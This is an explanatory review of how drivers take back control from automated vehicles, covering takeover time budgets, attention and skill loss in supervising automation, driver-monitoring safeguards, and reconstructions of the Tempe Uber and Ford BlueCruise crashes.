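Adding information to the takeover request, such as where the hazard is, does not necessarily make drivers take over faster. In an experiment by Tanshi and Söffker, drivers who saw an image of the hazard on a head-up display took longer to take over, presumably because looking at the image takes time. Tanshi and Söffker conclude that the time budget should include the time it takes to view the image. Zhang and colleagues found that requests indicating the hazard's direction did not shorten the average takeover time, although they might still lead to a better manoeuvre.

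A takeover request can also come in two stages, first a warning to get ready and then the instruction to act. One study found that drivers preferred a gap of 7 seconds between the two. With 9 seconds, they turned their attention back to what they had been doing.

Zhang and colleagues doubt that improving takeover requests is the best use of effort. Once a request includes a sound or a vibration, further refinements save perhaps a few tenths of a second. They would prefer training drivers to take over and using sensors with a longer range.

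### The slow drivers that an average hides

Takeover times are right-skewed because nobody responds in less than a few tenths of a second, while some drivers take much longer than the rest. A carmaker who designs for the average takeover time leaves those drivers without enough time.

The older drivers who were reading averaged 4.33 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.84. A lognormal distribution is a common choice for skewed times. It assumes that the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. The mean and standard deviation fix its two parameters:

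σ² = ln(1 + (1.84/4.33)²) = 0.166

μ = ln(4.33) − σ²/2 = 1.383

The median driver then takes e^1.383, or 4.0 seconds. The share of drivers who take longer than t seconds is the area under the standard normal curve above (ln t − μ)/σ. The table applies this method to three groups from the review by Liang and colleagues. In the last column, drivers have a time budget of 10 seconds, so those who take more than 6 seconds have less than 4 left.

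| Group | Mean (standard deviation) | Over 5 s | Over 7 s | Over 10 s | Under 4 s left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, reading, not urgent | 4.33 s (1.84) | 29% | 8% | 1.2% | 16% |
| Younger, reading, not urgent | 3.61 s (1.79) | 18% | 5% | 0.8% | 9% |
| Younger, no other task, urgent, light traffic | 2.58 s (0.97) | 2% | 0.2% | under 0.01% | 0.6% |

With 7 seconds to take over, the average driver in the first group has 2.7 seconds to spare, but about one in twelve would not touch the controls in time. With 10 seconds, drivers would fail to do so in about a dozen of every thousand requests.

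The least certain assumption behind these shares is the shape of the tail. Zhang and colleagues found that a lognormal curve fitted their 520 group averages better than a normal one, but individual drivers' times may be distributed differently. A normal curve with the same mean and standard deviation would put only 0.1% of the first group above 10 seconds, about a twelfth of the lognormal figure. The true share could also be higher. In 14 studies that reported both a mean and a median, the mean was about 12% larger, which indicates slightly more skew than in the example. A lognormal curve with that much skew and the same mean puts 2.4% above 10 seconds.

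The calculation also assumes that drivers would take as long with a 10-second budget as they did in the experiment, where they had no urgent reason to respond. Under pressure they would probably be faster. But the calculation assumes that everybody responds eventually, and Zhang and colleagues point out that some participants in takeover experiments never reacted and that researchers left them out of the averages.

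The 4-second minimum is the least reliable number in the table. It comes from one simulator experiment, which tested buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds. According to the review by Liang and colleagues, 4 seconds was the shortest buffer that met a collision rate set in advance. In a 2025 paper, the same three authors describe the experiment differently, reporting that every takeover succeeded and that drivers preferred 4 seconds. Whether 4 seconds is enough also depends on speed, since at a braking rate of 4 m/s² a car can stop in time only from 115 km/h or less.

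### How large a time budget do drivers need?

Most experiments have given drivers between 3 and 15 seconds to take over, and 7 seconds has become the usual choice. Drivers given less time take over faster but less smoothly. In the experiments that Liang and colleagues reviewed, drivers under time pressure tended to brake or steer harder than they needed to.

In a 2023 obstacle-avoidance study, 40 drivers aged 22 to 37 had to take over a simulated car travelling at 88 km/h, with another vehicle slanted across two lanes ahead. The request to take over came 3 or 5 seconds before impact, in light or heavy traffic. Drivers reversed the steering wheel at an average rate of 8.9 in light traffic with 5 seconds, and 13.8 to 14.6 in the three more urgent conditions. When the situation was more urgent, they started sooner but took longer to finish the manoeuvre and return control to the car. The experimenters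 stopped every run that ended in a collision and deleted its data, so the study describes only how successful drivers behave and cannot show how often drivers crash when given 3 seconds.

Liang and colleagues list eleven studies that recommend a time budget of between 5 and 15 seconds. Nine of these studies compared two or more budgets, and six of the nine recommended the longest one they tried. For example, experiments with 4 and 7 seconds recommended 7, and one with 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds recommended 15. Such results show that the shorter budgets were too short, but not where additional time stops helping.

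The recommendations also depend on what the researchers counted as a good takeover. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators and no agreed standard. One common indicator is the minimum time to collision, which is the closest the car came to hitting something, in seconds. A driver can improve it by braking hard, which is uncomfortable and may endanger the car behind. One study that weighed safety against efficiency tested time budgets of up to 60 seconds and considered 10 seconds acceptable. Another asked elderly drivers, who preferred 45 seconds to 15.

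Extra time can do harm, though there is less evidence for this than against short time budgets. A driver who sees nothing wrong may mistake an early takeover request for a false alarm and ignore it. Researchers who tested 7 seconds concluded that it was too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h. In another experiment, however, drivers who had 7 seconds showed poor awareness of the traffic around them. Because a long budget seems to reduce efficiency and attention but a short one can lead to a collision, a carmaker who is unsure should probably err on the long side.

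### Adapting the budget to the driver

A fixed time budget is too short for some drivers and longer than others need, while an adaptive one would vary with the driver and the situation. Tanshi and Söffker propose a formula that accounts for the driver's reaction time and experience and the demands of the scenario. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, asked how large a buffer a car should add to the predicted takeover time.

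In one simulator study, 57 drivers travelling at 100 km/h each took over nine times, always 7 seconds before reaching a crash that blocked the lane. The study varied the traffic, from none to 20 vehicles per kilometre, and the difficulty of a memory task that drivers did beforehand. All the drivers avoided the crash. Heavier traffic made them brake and steer harder and left them less satisfied, while the memory task had weaker effects. Drivers with a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds did best, with hardly any difference between 5 and 6. Most drivers wanted more than 7 seconds.

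These results are limited because every driver had the same 7 seconds, so a buffer of 5 to 6 seconds means that the driver responded within 1 to 2 seconds. The experiment shows that drivers who responded quickly did well, but not that a slower driver would do equally well if 5 seconds remained. It also could not test buffers longer than 7 seconds.

The drivers also said how much more or less time they would have preferred, and the researchers used their answers to derive a rule for setting the time budget. The car adds 6.35 seconds to the predicted takeover time if that time is 3 seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds otherwise. Oddly, this gives a driver with a predicted time of 2.9 seconds a budget of 9.25 seconds, but a slightly slower driver, at 3.1 seconds, only 8.4. The rule's average error in matching the drivers' stated preferences was 13% smaller than that of a fixed 7-second budget.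 But those preferences came from the same experiment, and nobody has yet driven with the rule in operation.

An adaptive budget also depends on predicting the driver's response time accurately. According to the review by Liang and colleagues, sensors in the wheel and pedals are a well-proven basis for this. Gaze-tracking cameras are strong predictors of slow responses but work poorly in low light or when the driver's face is covered, and heart-rate sensors pick up a lot of noise. Predictions from these signals would presumably be least reliable for the unusual drivers in the slow tail of response times, who need them most.

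The warning a car can give is also limited by how far ahead it can detect a hazard. At 130 km/h, the rule would give even a driver with a predicted takeover time of 2 seconds a time budget of 8.35 seconds. The car would travel about 300 m in that time, which is further than the best cameras reach. Liang, Calvert and van Lint intend the rule mainly for situations that are not time-critical.

### What a simulator leaves out

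Only 5 of the 129 studies used a real car, and nearly all the others used a simulator. Simulators let researchers repeat a dangerous situation exactly without hurting anyone, so there is no good substitute for them. But they differ from real driving in several ways that affect takeover times.

Participants in these experiments expect a request to take over. In the experiment by Liang, Kästle and colleagues, drivers practised first and then took over nine times, with each request arriving 30 to 60 seconds after the automation had started. By the third or fourth request, they must have known to expect one. Most of the 129 studies had the same people drive under several conditions, and Zhang and colleagues found that drivers were a second faster the second time. Some of the averages therefore describe drivers with more recent practice than any owner is likely to have, since an owner might receive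 one urgent request in months of driving.

The drives are also short. In the obstacle-avoidance study, a session of four takeovers lasted about 8 minutes. Zhang and colleagues expected the length of automated driving to matter, but could not include it in their analysis because many studies did not report it. They also could not include drowsiness. A driver may be much less alert after an hour in a self-driving car than after a minute in a simulator.

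However, participants in a simulator cannot be hurt and have less reason to hurry, so takeover times in an emergency on a real road might be shorter. Real danger might also make drivers panic and brake too hard. The simulator's realism seems to matter less, since Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in takeover times between simple desktop set-ups and advanced simulators with moving platforms after allowing for other factors.

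The choice of participants also distorts the results. Universities often recruit students, and Tanshi and Söffker's experiment had nobody older than 35. Liang, Kästle and colleagues recruited a wider range of ages, but their eye-tracking equipment limited them to people who could drive without glasses.

Simulator results are therefore more reliable for comparisons than for absolute times. If a handheld phone slows drivers in a simulator, it very likely slows them on the road, but nobody can say precisely by how much. The average takeover time on a real road could be shorter or longer than 2.72 seconds. The slowest takeovers almost certainly take longer on the road than in the experiments, which leave out people who never respond and seldom include very tired drivers. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their data to set a safe time budget or estimate crash risk. Accidents may come from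 drivers far outside the range the experiments cover, such as one who has fallen asleep.

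## What does monitoring an automated system do to attention and skill?

Many drivers in the takeover experiments had let the car drive for only a few minutes before the takeover request. A Level 2 driver or a train driver may supervise for hours a day, year after year. Since the 1980s, psychologists have argued that such work weakens the abilities needed for a takeover. Evidence from drivers in the field only partly supports this argument.

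### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote the classic paper on this subject, *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She drew mainly on industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. She argued that designers who think operators are unreliable try to remove them by automating whatever they know how to automate. The operator keeps the rest, including handling abnormal cases and watching the automation in case it fails.

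Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Bainbridge argued that physical skills decay without use, especially the judgement of how much to adjust and when, so an expert who has only watched for a long time may control like a beginner. If the output then swings, the operator can't easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or their own clumsy control. Operators also need more skill than usual when they take over, because something has gone wrong.

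An operator who takes over needs to know how the plant behaves and what state it is in. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by trying things and seeing the result, so they do not retain theory learned only in the classroom. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to act at once knows only the minimum about the plant's current state.

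Monitoring is also difficult because owners install automation to do the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to judge whether it is doing the job well. If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the operator can't check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Bainbridge concluded that automation gives operators a task that only someone actively controlling the system could do. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. She made an exception for plants with frequent alarms, where operators stay in practice through their ordinary work.

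This account is mostly reasoning from a handful of studies, and it gives a one-sided picture of the operator. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a reply to Bainbridge, criticizes human factors engineers for treating variability in human performance as a liability to control, and argues that training, procedures and automation work only because people adapt them to circumstances. That is probably right, but people can also adapt to a reliable machine by no longer watching it.

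### Watching for rare events

Bainbridge relied on Norman Mackworth's research on how vigilance declines. In Mackworth's best-known experiment, people watched a pointer step round a blank dial for two hours and reported the occasional double step. They missed more of these after the first half-hour. Bainbridge concluded from such studies that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens.

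Bainbridge proposed using an automatic alarm to detect faults, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm fails. Factories sometimes make operators keep a log so that they have to look at the instruments, but she observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

A road is busier than a blank dial, so the half-hour figure may not apply to driving. But the European Union Agency for Railways' *Automation and mental workload* describes a conscientious Level 2 driver who has to follow the road while also working out what the automation is about to do from little more than a small icon. Watching this closely is tiring, and people can't sustain it for long.

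### Losing the picture

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is around them, what it means and what will probably happen next. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested how automation affects it by giving people a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that makes or suggests decisions. They varied how much control people kept, and then the expert system failed.

People with lower situation awareness took longer to decide what to do after the failure. The loss of awareness depended strongly on how much control people had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, which is central to being out of the loop. In their view, someone who is given a decision does not absorb the information behind it as well as someone who has to make one.

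This result concerns decisions in a navigation task, so it supports claims about emergency braking only by analogy. It agrees with the later simulator finding that drivers who were more aware of the traffic took over faster. It also suggests that a person who keeps doing part of the work will be better able to take over than one who does none of it, which is the idea behind shared steering.

### Too little to do

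Mark Young, who wrote the European agency's paper, is a former rail accident investigator who has studied underload for almost thirty years. *Staying in Control* (Young, 2024) contrasts his theory with an older one, in which attention has a fixed capacity and an easy task leaves plenty to spare for an emergency. Young thinks that capacity shrinks when a task demands little, so an emergency that a busy driver could have handled exceeds it.

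To test whether attention shrinks when demand is low, Young gave drivers in a simulator a second task, deciding whether pairs of rotated figures were the same, and tracked their eyes. If attention has a fixed size, a driver who looks at the figures for twice as long should answer about twice as many. Fewer answers for the same looking time indicate that attention has shrunk. Young reports that attention typically shrinks within the first minute of low demand and that full recovery can take up to a minute, although developers aim for 10 to 15 seconds.

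Drivers in experiments usually took over within a few seconds. If Young's estimate is right, a driver can take over that quickly, and pass a takeover-time test, while their attention is still well below normal.

In another of Young's simulator studies, the car ahead slowed and the automation failed to respond. Both skilled and less experienced drivers had been supervising the automation, but the less experienced ones were more likely to crash. Young attributes the difference to a braking reflex that skilled drivers build up over years of driving. So some drivers can still respond after a period of underload, but that ability comes from manual practice.

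Young's account and the vigilance account imply different remedies. If watching exhausts people, as the vigilance account holds, they need breaks, but if it gives them too little to do, as Young argues, they need more work. Young suggests related tasks, such as giving a running commentary on the road. Both accounts may be true of the same drive at different moments, which makes a single remedy hard to design. Investigators also linked the open doors at Finchley Road to underload.

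### Trusting the machine too much

Users have little reason to check a system that seldom fails. Klauer, a driving safety researcher, cites an experiment by Llaneras and colleagues in which drivers could let a simple but reliable system control steering and speed. Most took up other tasks that were moderately or very complex and looked away from the road for longer.

That could be boredom as much as trust. A 2020 study by Boos and colleagues, which separates the two better, found that drivers who knew they had to supervise the system still neglected to, partly because they were too confident in it.

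*Takeover performance according to the level of disengagement during automated driving* (Gallouin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports a simulator study in which 40 people each took over 16 times at 90 km/h. They had an average of 4.2 seconds to avoid a collision, and each condition covered about 160 takeovers.

| What the driver was doing | Takeover request | Collisions | Share of takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
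| Supervising | No | 48 | 30% |
| Supervising | Yes | 24 | 15% |
| Playing a word game on a tablet | Yes | 27 | 17% |
| Reclining with eyes closed | Yes | 40 | 25% |

The supervisors who received no takeover request had the task of a Level 2 driver, and they crashed more often than people who had been lying back with their eyes shut. Gallouin and colleagues take this as a sign that drivers neglect supervision. Another possible explanation is that supervisors who see a slow car ahead may wait to find out whether the automation will deal with it, whereas a request tells them at once that they need to act. The drives lasted between two and a little over four minutes, so long hours of watching can't explain the result.

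### Not knowing which mode is on

Many automated vehicles have several modes, and an operator who is mistaken about which one is on can do what would be right in a different mode. For example, a Tesla can control speed and steering together, speed alone, or neither. A driver who thinks both are on when only speed control is running sees no reason to steer.

The standard example of mode confusion is the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg. Endsley's slides on automation list it as a possible mode error, in which the crew may have set a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute instead of a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. At an approach speed of about 145 knots, 3.3 degrees is roughly 850 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have descended about four times too fast. An accident whose cause is uncertain is weaker evidence than an experiment, but this one illustrates why better attention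 doesn't cure mode confusion, since a pilot can watch closely and still misread what a number means.

### Skill without practice

Bainbridge's evidence on skill and Young's braking experiment both compare experienced operators with inexperienced ones. Neither follows the same people through years of supervising automation, so they are stronger evidence that practice matters than of how fast skill fades without it.

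Bainbridge worried most about the next generation of operators. The first supervisors of automated plants relied on experience from running them by hand, which their successors would never gain. Car owners are less exposed to this problem because most still drive themselves for part of every week. The risk is greater on an automated metro, where a driver may spend nearly every shift in automatic operation.

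### Drowsiness and sleep

In the experiment by Gallouin and colleagues, drivers with their eyes closed took 1.41 seconds on average to act, compared with 1.01 seconds for supervisors who received a request. Closed eyes are only a mild stand-in for sleep, because these drivers were awake and expected the request.

It is not clear that automation makes drivers sleepy. In one field study of Level 2 cars, using the automation did not in itself increase fatigue. Drivers tended to switch it on when driving was undemanding and they were already at risk of tiring. This is only limited reassurance about safety, because a tired driver must still be ready to take over from the automation.

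The AAA Foundation's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) describes a project that should produce better data. The foundation, an American road safety charity, is working with Virginia Tech on records from more than 230 drivers of Level 2 vehicles, some observed for up to 18 months. One aim is to see whether drivers turn the system on because they are getting drowsy.

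### The MIT study of Tesla drivers

The best-known evidence against all this is *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study in which Fridman and colleagues used cameras to record Tesla owners and borrowers driving with Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. They concluded that the drivers kept their "functional vigilance", meaning that they could spot critical events and judge when and where to switch from manual driving to supervising the automation.

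Drivers in a study by Fridman and colleagues covered 34.8% of their miles on Autopilot. Of the 18,928 Autopilot disengagements the study examined, 8,729 involved "tricky situations" that could in theory have led to a crash. Slashdot's *MIT Study*, which gives a slightly lower count of 8,682, reports that drivers acted before the problem developed in 90.6% of cases and responded to it in good time in 4.5%. The other 4.9% were classed as "other". None of the cases involved a slow response or a missed hazard.

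None of the 8,682 tricky situations led to a slow or missed response. If the situations were independent, the true rate of such failures among these drivers was very probably below about 1 in 2,900. But tricky situations were common. Slashdot gives a total of 323,384 miles, which implies about 112,500 on Autopilot, or one tricky situation every 13 miles. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year on Autopilot would meet about 770 of them, so even a failure rate of 1 in 2,900 would mean a slow or missed response roughly every four years.

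These drivers ended an Autopilot session every six miles or so, which may also have helped them stay alert, since vigilance declines when nothing happens. Fridman and colleagues suggested that Autopilot's imperfections may have kept drivers familiar with its limits. If so, Autopilot was unreliable enough to keep its users in practice, like Bainbridge's plant with frequent alarms, and a more reliable system might make drivers worse at supervising it.

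Fridman and colleagues started from disengagements, so their method also misses failures in which the driver never noticed a hazard and Autopilot happened to handle it. The data included no crashes, but serious crashes are so rare that attentive drivers would usually have none in 112,500 miles either.

The journalist Edward Niedermeyer raises further objections about the sample in The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High "Functional Vigilance" Among Autopilot Users*. Fridman's team recruited owners partly through Tesla fan forums, where many members own Tesla shares and might drive carefully for the cameras. It also screened the short-term participants and gave them more training than an ordinary buyer gets. The paper had not passed peer review. Niedermeyer discloses a quarrel with Fridman, who had blocked him on Twitter, but his points about recruitment don't depend on it. Fridman and colleagues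 also acknowledged some limits, including that the owners were technically minded and that problems might appear only over a longer period.

*Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, commissioned by the American road safety regulator NHTSA, also found careful drivers in a different sample. Researchers lent ten vehicles to 120 people for four weeks each, and the drivers covered 70,384 miles with both steering and speed automated. They did other things at the wheel, but the automation did not lead them to do so more often, and their behaviour was consistent with active supervision.

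### What changes with experience

Four weeks may be too short for a study to detect a decline in attention. AAA Foundation (2023) reported that drivers new to Level 2 automation may pay more attention to the road with it on than when driving by hand, as one would expect with an unfamiliar system. After six weeks of use, their attention with the automation on had fallen significantly, at least on simple roads.

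An older trial by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, found a quicker change. According to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, drivers of a Volvo with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system, were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually, even though the car requires hands on the wheel.

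IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a larger Volvo trial, in which 29 volunteers in three groups each drove for a month. The first two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. But the third, whom the researchers had chosen because they drove a lot on motorways, from the start spent more than 30% of their time with the automation on doing other things. The research paper on the trial, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, suggests that people who drive mostly where the system works well may skip the initial cautious phase.

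AAA (2020), the American motoring association, found a similar split between two sets of drivers. Drivers in one set had 50% higher odds of doing something else when speed and steering were both automated, and 80% higher odds of doing a task that used their eyes or hands. For someone who does something else 20% of the time when driving by hand, 50% higher odds would mean about 27%. The other set showed no such increase. VTTI, Virginia Tech's transport research institute, linked the difference to experience, because drivers who already knew the systems were almost twice as likely to drive distracted with them active. The two reports probably draw on the same recordings, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

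In *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?*, Klauer, Dunn and colleagues (2026) combined four sets of recordings from ordinary driving. Drivers did other tasks more often, and for a larger share of the time, when Level 2 was active than when it was available but off. Drivers without Level 2 experience took longer over tasks on the central display than experienced drivers, so experience may shorten each distraction even where it makes distraction more common.

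Drivers in these field comparisons were not randomly assigned to use automation. People turn it on when the road is easy, and they might pick up a phone on an easy road anyway. That may explain some of the gap, but it does not readily explain why inattention grows month by month in the same drivers. *Automated driving experiences, attention, and intentions following extensive on-road usage* (Sanbonmatsu, Crabtree and colleagues, 2024) also found rising inattention among new users on the road.

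Electrek reported that a later analysis from the same MIT programme found drivers noticeably less attentive with Autopilot on. The analysis used glances around 290 driver-initiated disengagements, according to Input's *Tesla's Autopilot makes drivers less attentive to the road*. The two MIT results are compatible, because drivers can look away more often and still look back in time for nearly every hazard, but miss one that arrives during a long glance away from the road.

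### Checking hands and eyes

Carmakers try to keep drivers attentive while supervising the automation by monitoring them. The cheaper method detects hands on the wheel, either with a touch sensor or by measuring the small turning force that hands exert. The other uses a camera to follow the driver's head or eyes.

Hands on the wheel are a poor sign of attention. Shutko, Osafo-Yeboah and colleagues (2018), in *Driver Behavior While Operating Partially Automated Systems*, found that whether Tesla drivers kept their hands on the wheel had no relation to where they were looking. A camera that monitors the driver's face should catch someone reading a phone, but no system on the market can detect that a driver facing the road is thinking about something else. IIHS has also tested carmakers' safeguards and rated most of the systems poor, according to Motor1's *IIHS*.

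### Escalating alerts and lockouts

When the monitoring finds a driver inattentive, most systems escalate their response. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, studied how drivers respond to this escalation over time by giving 14 people who had never used partial automation a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At that time, Autopilot inferred attention only from the steering wheel and its controls.

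The system's first alert was silent, a small icon and a flashing blue light on the central screen. If the driver did not respond, a tone sounded up to about 15 seconds later, followed by more tones. Finally, the car slowed down and locked the driver out of automated steering for the rest of the trip. At 130 km/h, a driver looking at a phone could travel about 540 m in those 15 seconds before hearing an alert.

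Between the first week and the fourth, the drivers' escalated alerts per 1,000 Autopilot miles fell by 64%, and lockouts fell from nine to one. But first alerts rose by 26%, to 331 per 1,000 miles, or about one every three miles. Mueller and colleagues think the drivers had learned how long they could look away before the alerts became unpleasant. Over the weeks, the drivers also spent more time around the alerts with no hands on the wheel and more time on other activities.

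Stopping an alert took little attention. Drivers usually nudged the steering wheel, but in 14% of cases they turned a scroll wheel mounted on it, and in 3% they used a knee or another part of the body. In about half of the alerts that didn't escalate, the driver already had a hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to detect. These unnecessary alerts give drivers a reason to treat them as a nuisance.

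One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, and some drivers tried to turn the system back on within seconds. The number of lockouts fell, perhaps because the penalty works, or perhaps only because drivers learned the timing. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it had only 14 drivers, 12 of them men, and no comparison group without alerts. It does show that drivers change their behaviour to suit whatever the system measures. Safeguards would help more if they measured something closer to attention and responded sooner, though drivers would presumably look for ways around those too.

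### Steering together

Haptic shared control keeps the driver's hands busy instead of checking on them. Person and machine steer through the same wheel, and each feels the other's force. In a simple version, a motor turns the wheel towards the angle the machine prefers:

motor torque = K × (preferred angle − actual angle)

The factor K sets how much authority the machine has. To hold the wheel 10 degrees from the machine's target angle, a driver has to apply 1 newton metre of torque when K is 0.1 newton metres per degree, which is easy, and 5 newton metres when K is 0.5, which is a struggle. A system can lower K gradually during a takeover, so that the driver feels control pass over several seconds.

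*Human-Machine Collaboration for Automated Vehicles via an Intelligent Two-Phase Haptic Interface* (2020) describes a system that adjusts the driver's control authority to their attention and muscular state. Its developers point out that the system sorts those states into only a few levels, which may make the transfer of control less smooth, and that these two signals may not be enough to judge whether a driver is ready to take over.

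The best reason to expect shared steering to help is the experiment by Endsley and Kiris, in which people who kept more control lost less awareness. It is less clear whether that benefit would last through months of use. A driver could rest both hands on the wheel and let the motor steer, much as the Volvo drivers gradually took their hands off the wheel. Shared steering also can't help a Level 3 driver who has let go of the wheel to read a book.

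### Spells of manual driving

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or providing a simulator if that was impractical. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching it to manual.

Accident investigators have recommended manual spells too, according to Young, who supports the idea but isn't sure whether people need variety or a steady workload. If attention shrinks within the first minute of low demand, as in his figures, a ten-minute manual spell will stop helping alertness soon after the automation returns. Its benefit for skill should last much longer. Manual spells therefore make more sense as practice than as a way to keep operators alert, and each one adds two handovers to the journey.

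Car drivers already have spells of manual driving, since they take over in towns and at difficult junctions. This maintains their ordinary driving skill but doesn't give them practice at handling a sudden motorway emergency. Few people get that practice from driving by hand either.

### Training

Training can correct what drivers believe about a system. In one trial, researchers randomly assigned 36 people with no experience of vehicle automation to different kinds of instruction, including hands-on practice in a simulator. Lessons on how the system works and where it fails improved understanding most. Drivers who received these lessons scored higher on quizzes than a comparison group and were better at recognising situations that called for manual control. They also used lane keeping and adaptive cruise control about 1.4 times as often on the road, so they spent more time exposed to the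 systems' limits.

*Training Drivers on L2 Automated Systems* (2026), a report from Virginia Tech, says that drivers prefer to learn by trial and error, although formal instruction gives them a better understanding. It suggests offering lessons inside the car, but says nobody knows whether drivers would use them. The AAA Foundation's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* describes a test of whether they would. Participants could choose whether to open the training, and believed they were simply trying out a new electric car.

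Knowledge does not keep people watching either. The 14 Tesla drivers who learned to time their alerts had each first received half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour of training on the road. Bainbridge recommended simulators for emergencies but cautioned that they can only reproduce faults someone has thought of. Operators therefore have to learn general ways of working out a problem, which take longer to apply than a practised reaction.

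## What happened on the road when control came back too late?

Some takeovers on the road fail because even an attentive driver would not have had time to avoid a crash. In others, an attentive driver would have had enough time, but the actual driver was looking at a phone or a screen. To tell the two apart, investigators work out second by second what the car detected, when it warned the driver and what the driver did.

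The table sets out four crashes in this way, with all times in seconds before impact.

| | Tempe, 2018 | San Antonio, 2024 | Philadelphia, 2024 | Anhui, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed before the crash | 71 km/h | 120 km/h | 117 km/h | 116 km/h |
| Car detected the hazard | 5.6 s | No detection recorded | 0.4 s | 2 to 4 s |
| Car warned of the hazard | 0.2 s | No warning recorded | Under 0.2 s, if at all | 2 to 4 s |
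| Driver's first input | 0.02 s | None | None | 1 to 3 s |
| Could an attentive person have avoided it? | Very probably | Probably, as the driver ahead did | Perhaps, but not easily at that speed | Unclear |

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber was using to test automated driving hit and killed her. The car was driving itself, and an employee in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, much like a Level 2 driver.

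*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), is the official reconstruction of the crash. The NTSB investigates transport accidents and recommends changes, but does not write the rules.

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was 107 m ahead. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane. It also had no provision for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. With 1.5 seconds left, it planned to steer around her, but at 1.2 seconds it calculated that she was in the car's path and that the plan no longer worked.

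Uber had programmed the car to delay braking for one second in such an emergency, to avoid violent manoeuvres after false alarms. During that second the software checked the hazard and Uber expected the operator to step in, but no alert sounded. By the end of the second, the car could no longer avoid Herzberg within the braking limit Uber had set. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften a collision, so it sounded an alert and began to slow gently 0.2 seconds before impact.

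The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact, looked up about 1 second before, and began to steer with 0.02 seconds left. She reacted about as quickly as manufacturers' test drivers, who took 1.14 seconds on average, but she looked up too late.

An attentive operator would have had longer to react than the roughly 2 seconds for which the car's video shows Herzberg. NTSB investigators who visited the site at night found that people there could see considerably further than the video suggests. In a police test, an officer driving the same car at walking pace could see a colleague in dark clothing from 194 m away. The investigators assumed that an attentive operator might not have noticed Herzberg until the car came out of a bend onto the straight, 74 m away and 3.9 seconds before impact, because drivers in a bend seldom look beyond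 their own lane.

They concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond. That estimate is probably too low, because it appears to subtract the full 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the time it would have taken to reach her at full speed. A car braking to a stop covers only half the distance it would cover at constant speed in the same time. With the car's measured braking of 9 m/s², the formula for T gives 2.7 seconds from the start of the straight and 4.3 seconds from the radar's first detection. At a milder 4 m/s², it gives 1.3 seconds from the start of the straight.

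Even a late response might have saved Herzberg, because a slower car would have given her time to walk clear. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash with its own emergency braking switched on. Uber had disabled it during automated driving, partly because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. In the simulations, braking began 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact. The car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, so these results are somewhat optimistic.

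Tempe is therefore an example of either kind of failure, depending on whether the operator's time is counted from the alert or from when Herzberg became visible. Nobody can respond usefully to an alert that comes 0.2 seconds before impact. Even an alert 1.2 seconds before impact, when the software recognised the emergency, would have left about 0.1 seconds to begin full braking. But an attentive operator could have seen Herzberg without an alert. The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause. It also faulted Uber for rarely checking on its operators and for cutting the crew from two people to one.

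### Two Fords in hands-free mode

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary cars at night, eight days apart. Both were using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, and neither the cars nor their drivers braked or steered before impact. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers both crashes.

In San Antonio, Texas, the Ford hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of a motorway, killing the Honda's driver. In the last five seconds before the crash, a camera on the steering column recorded the Ford's driver looking mostly at the central screen, which would have shown his route to a charging station. He looked at the road three times, for no more than 0.4 seconds in total.

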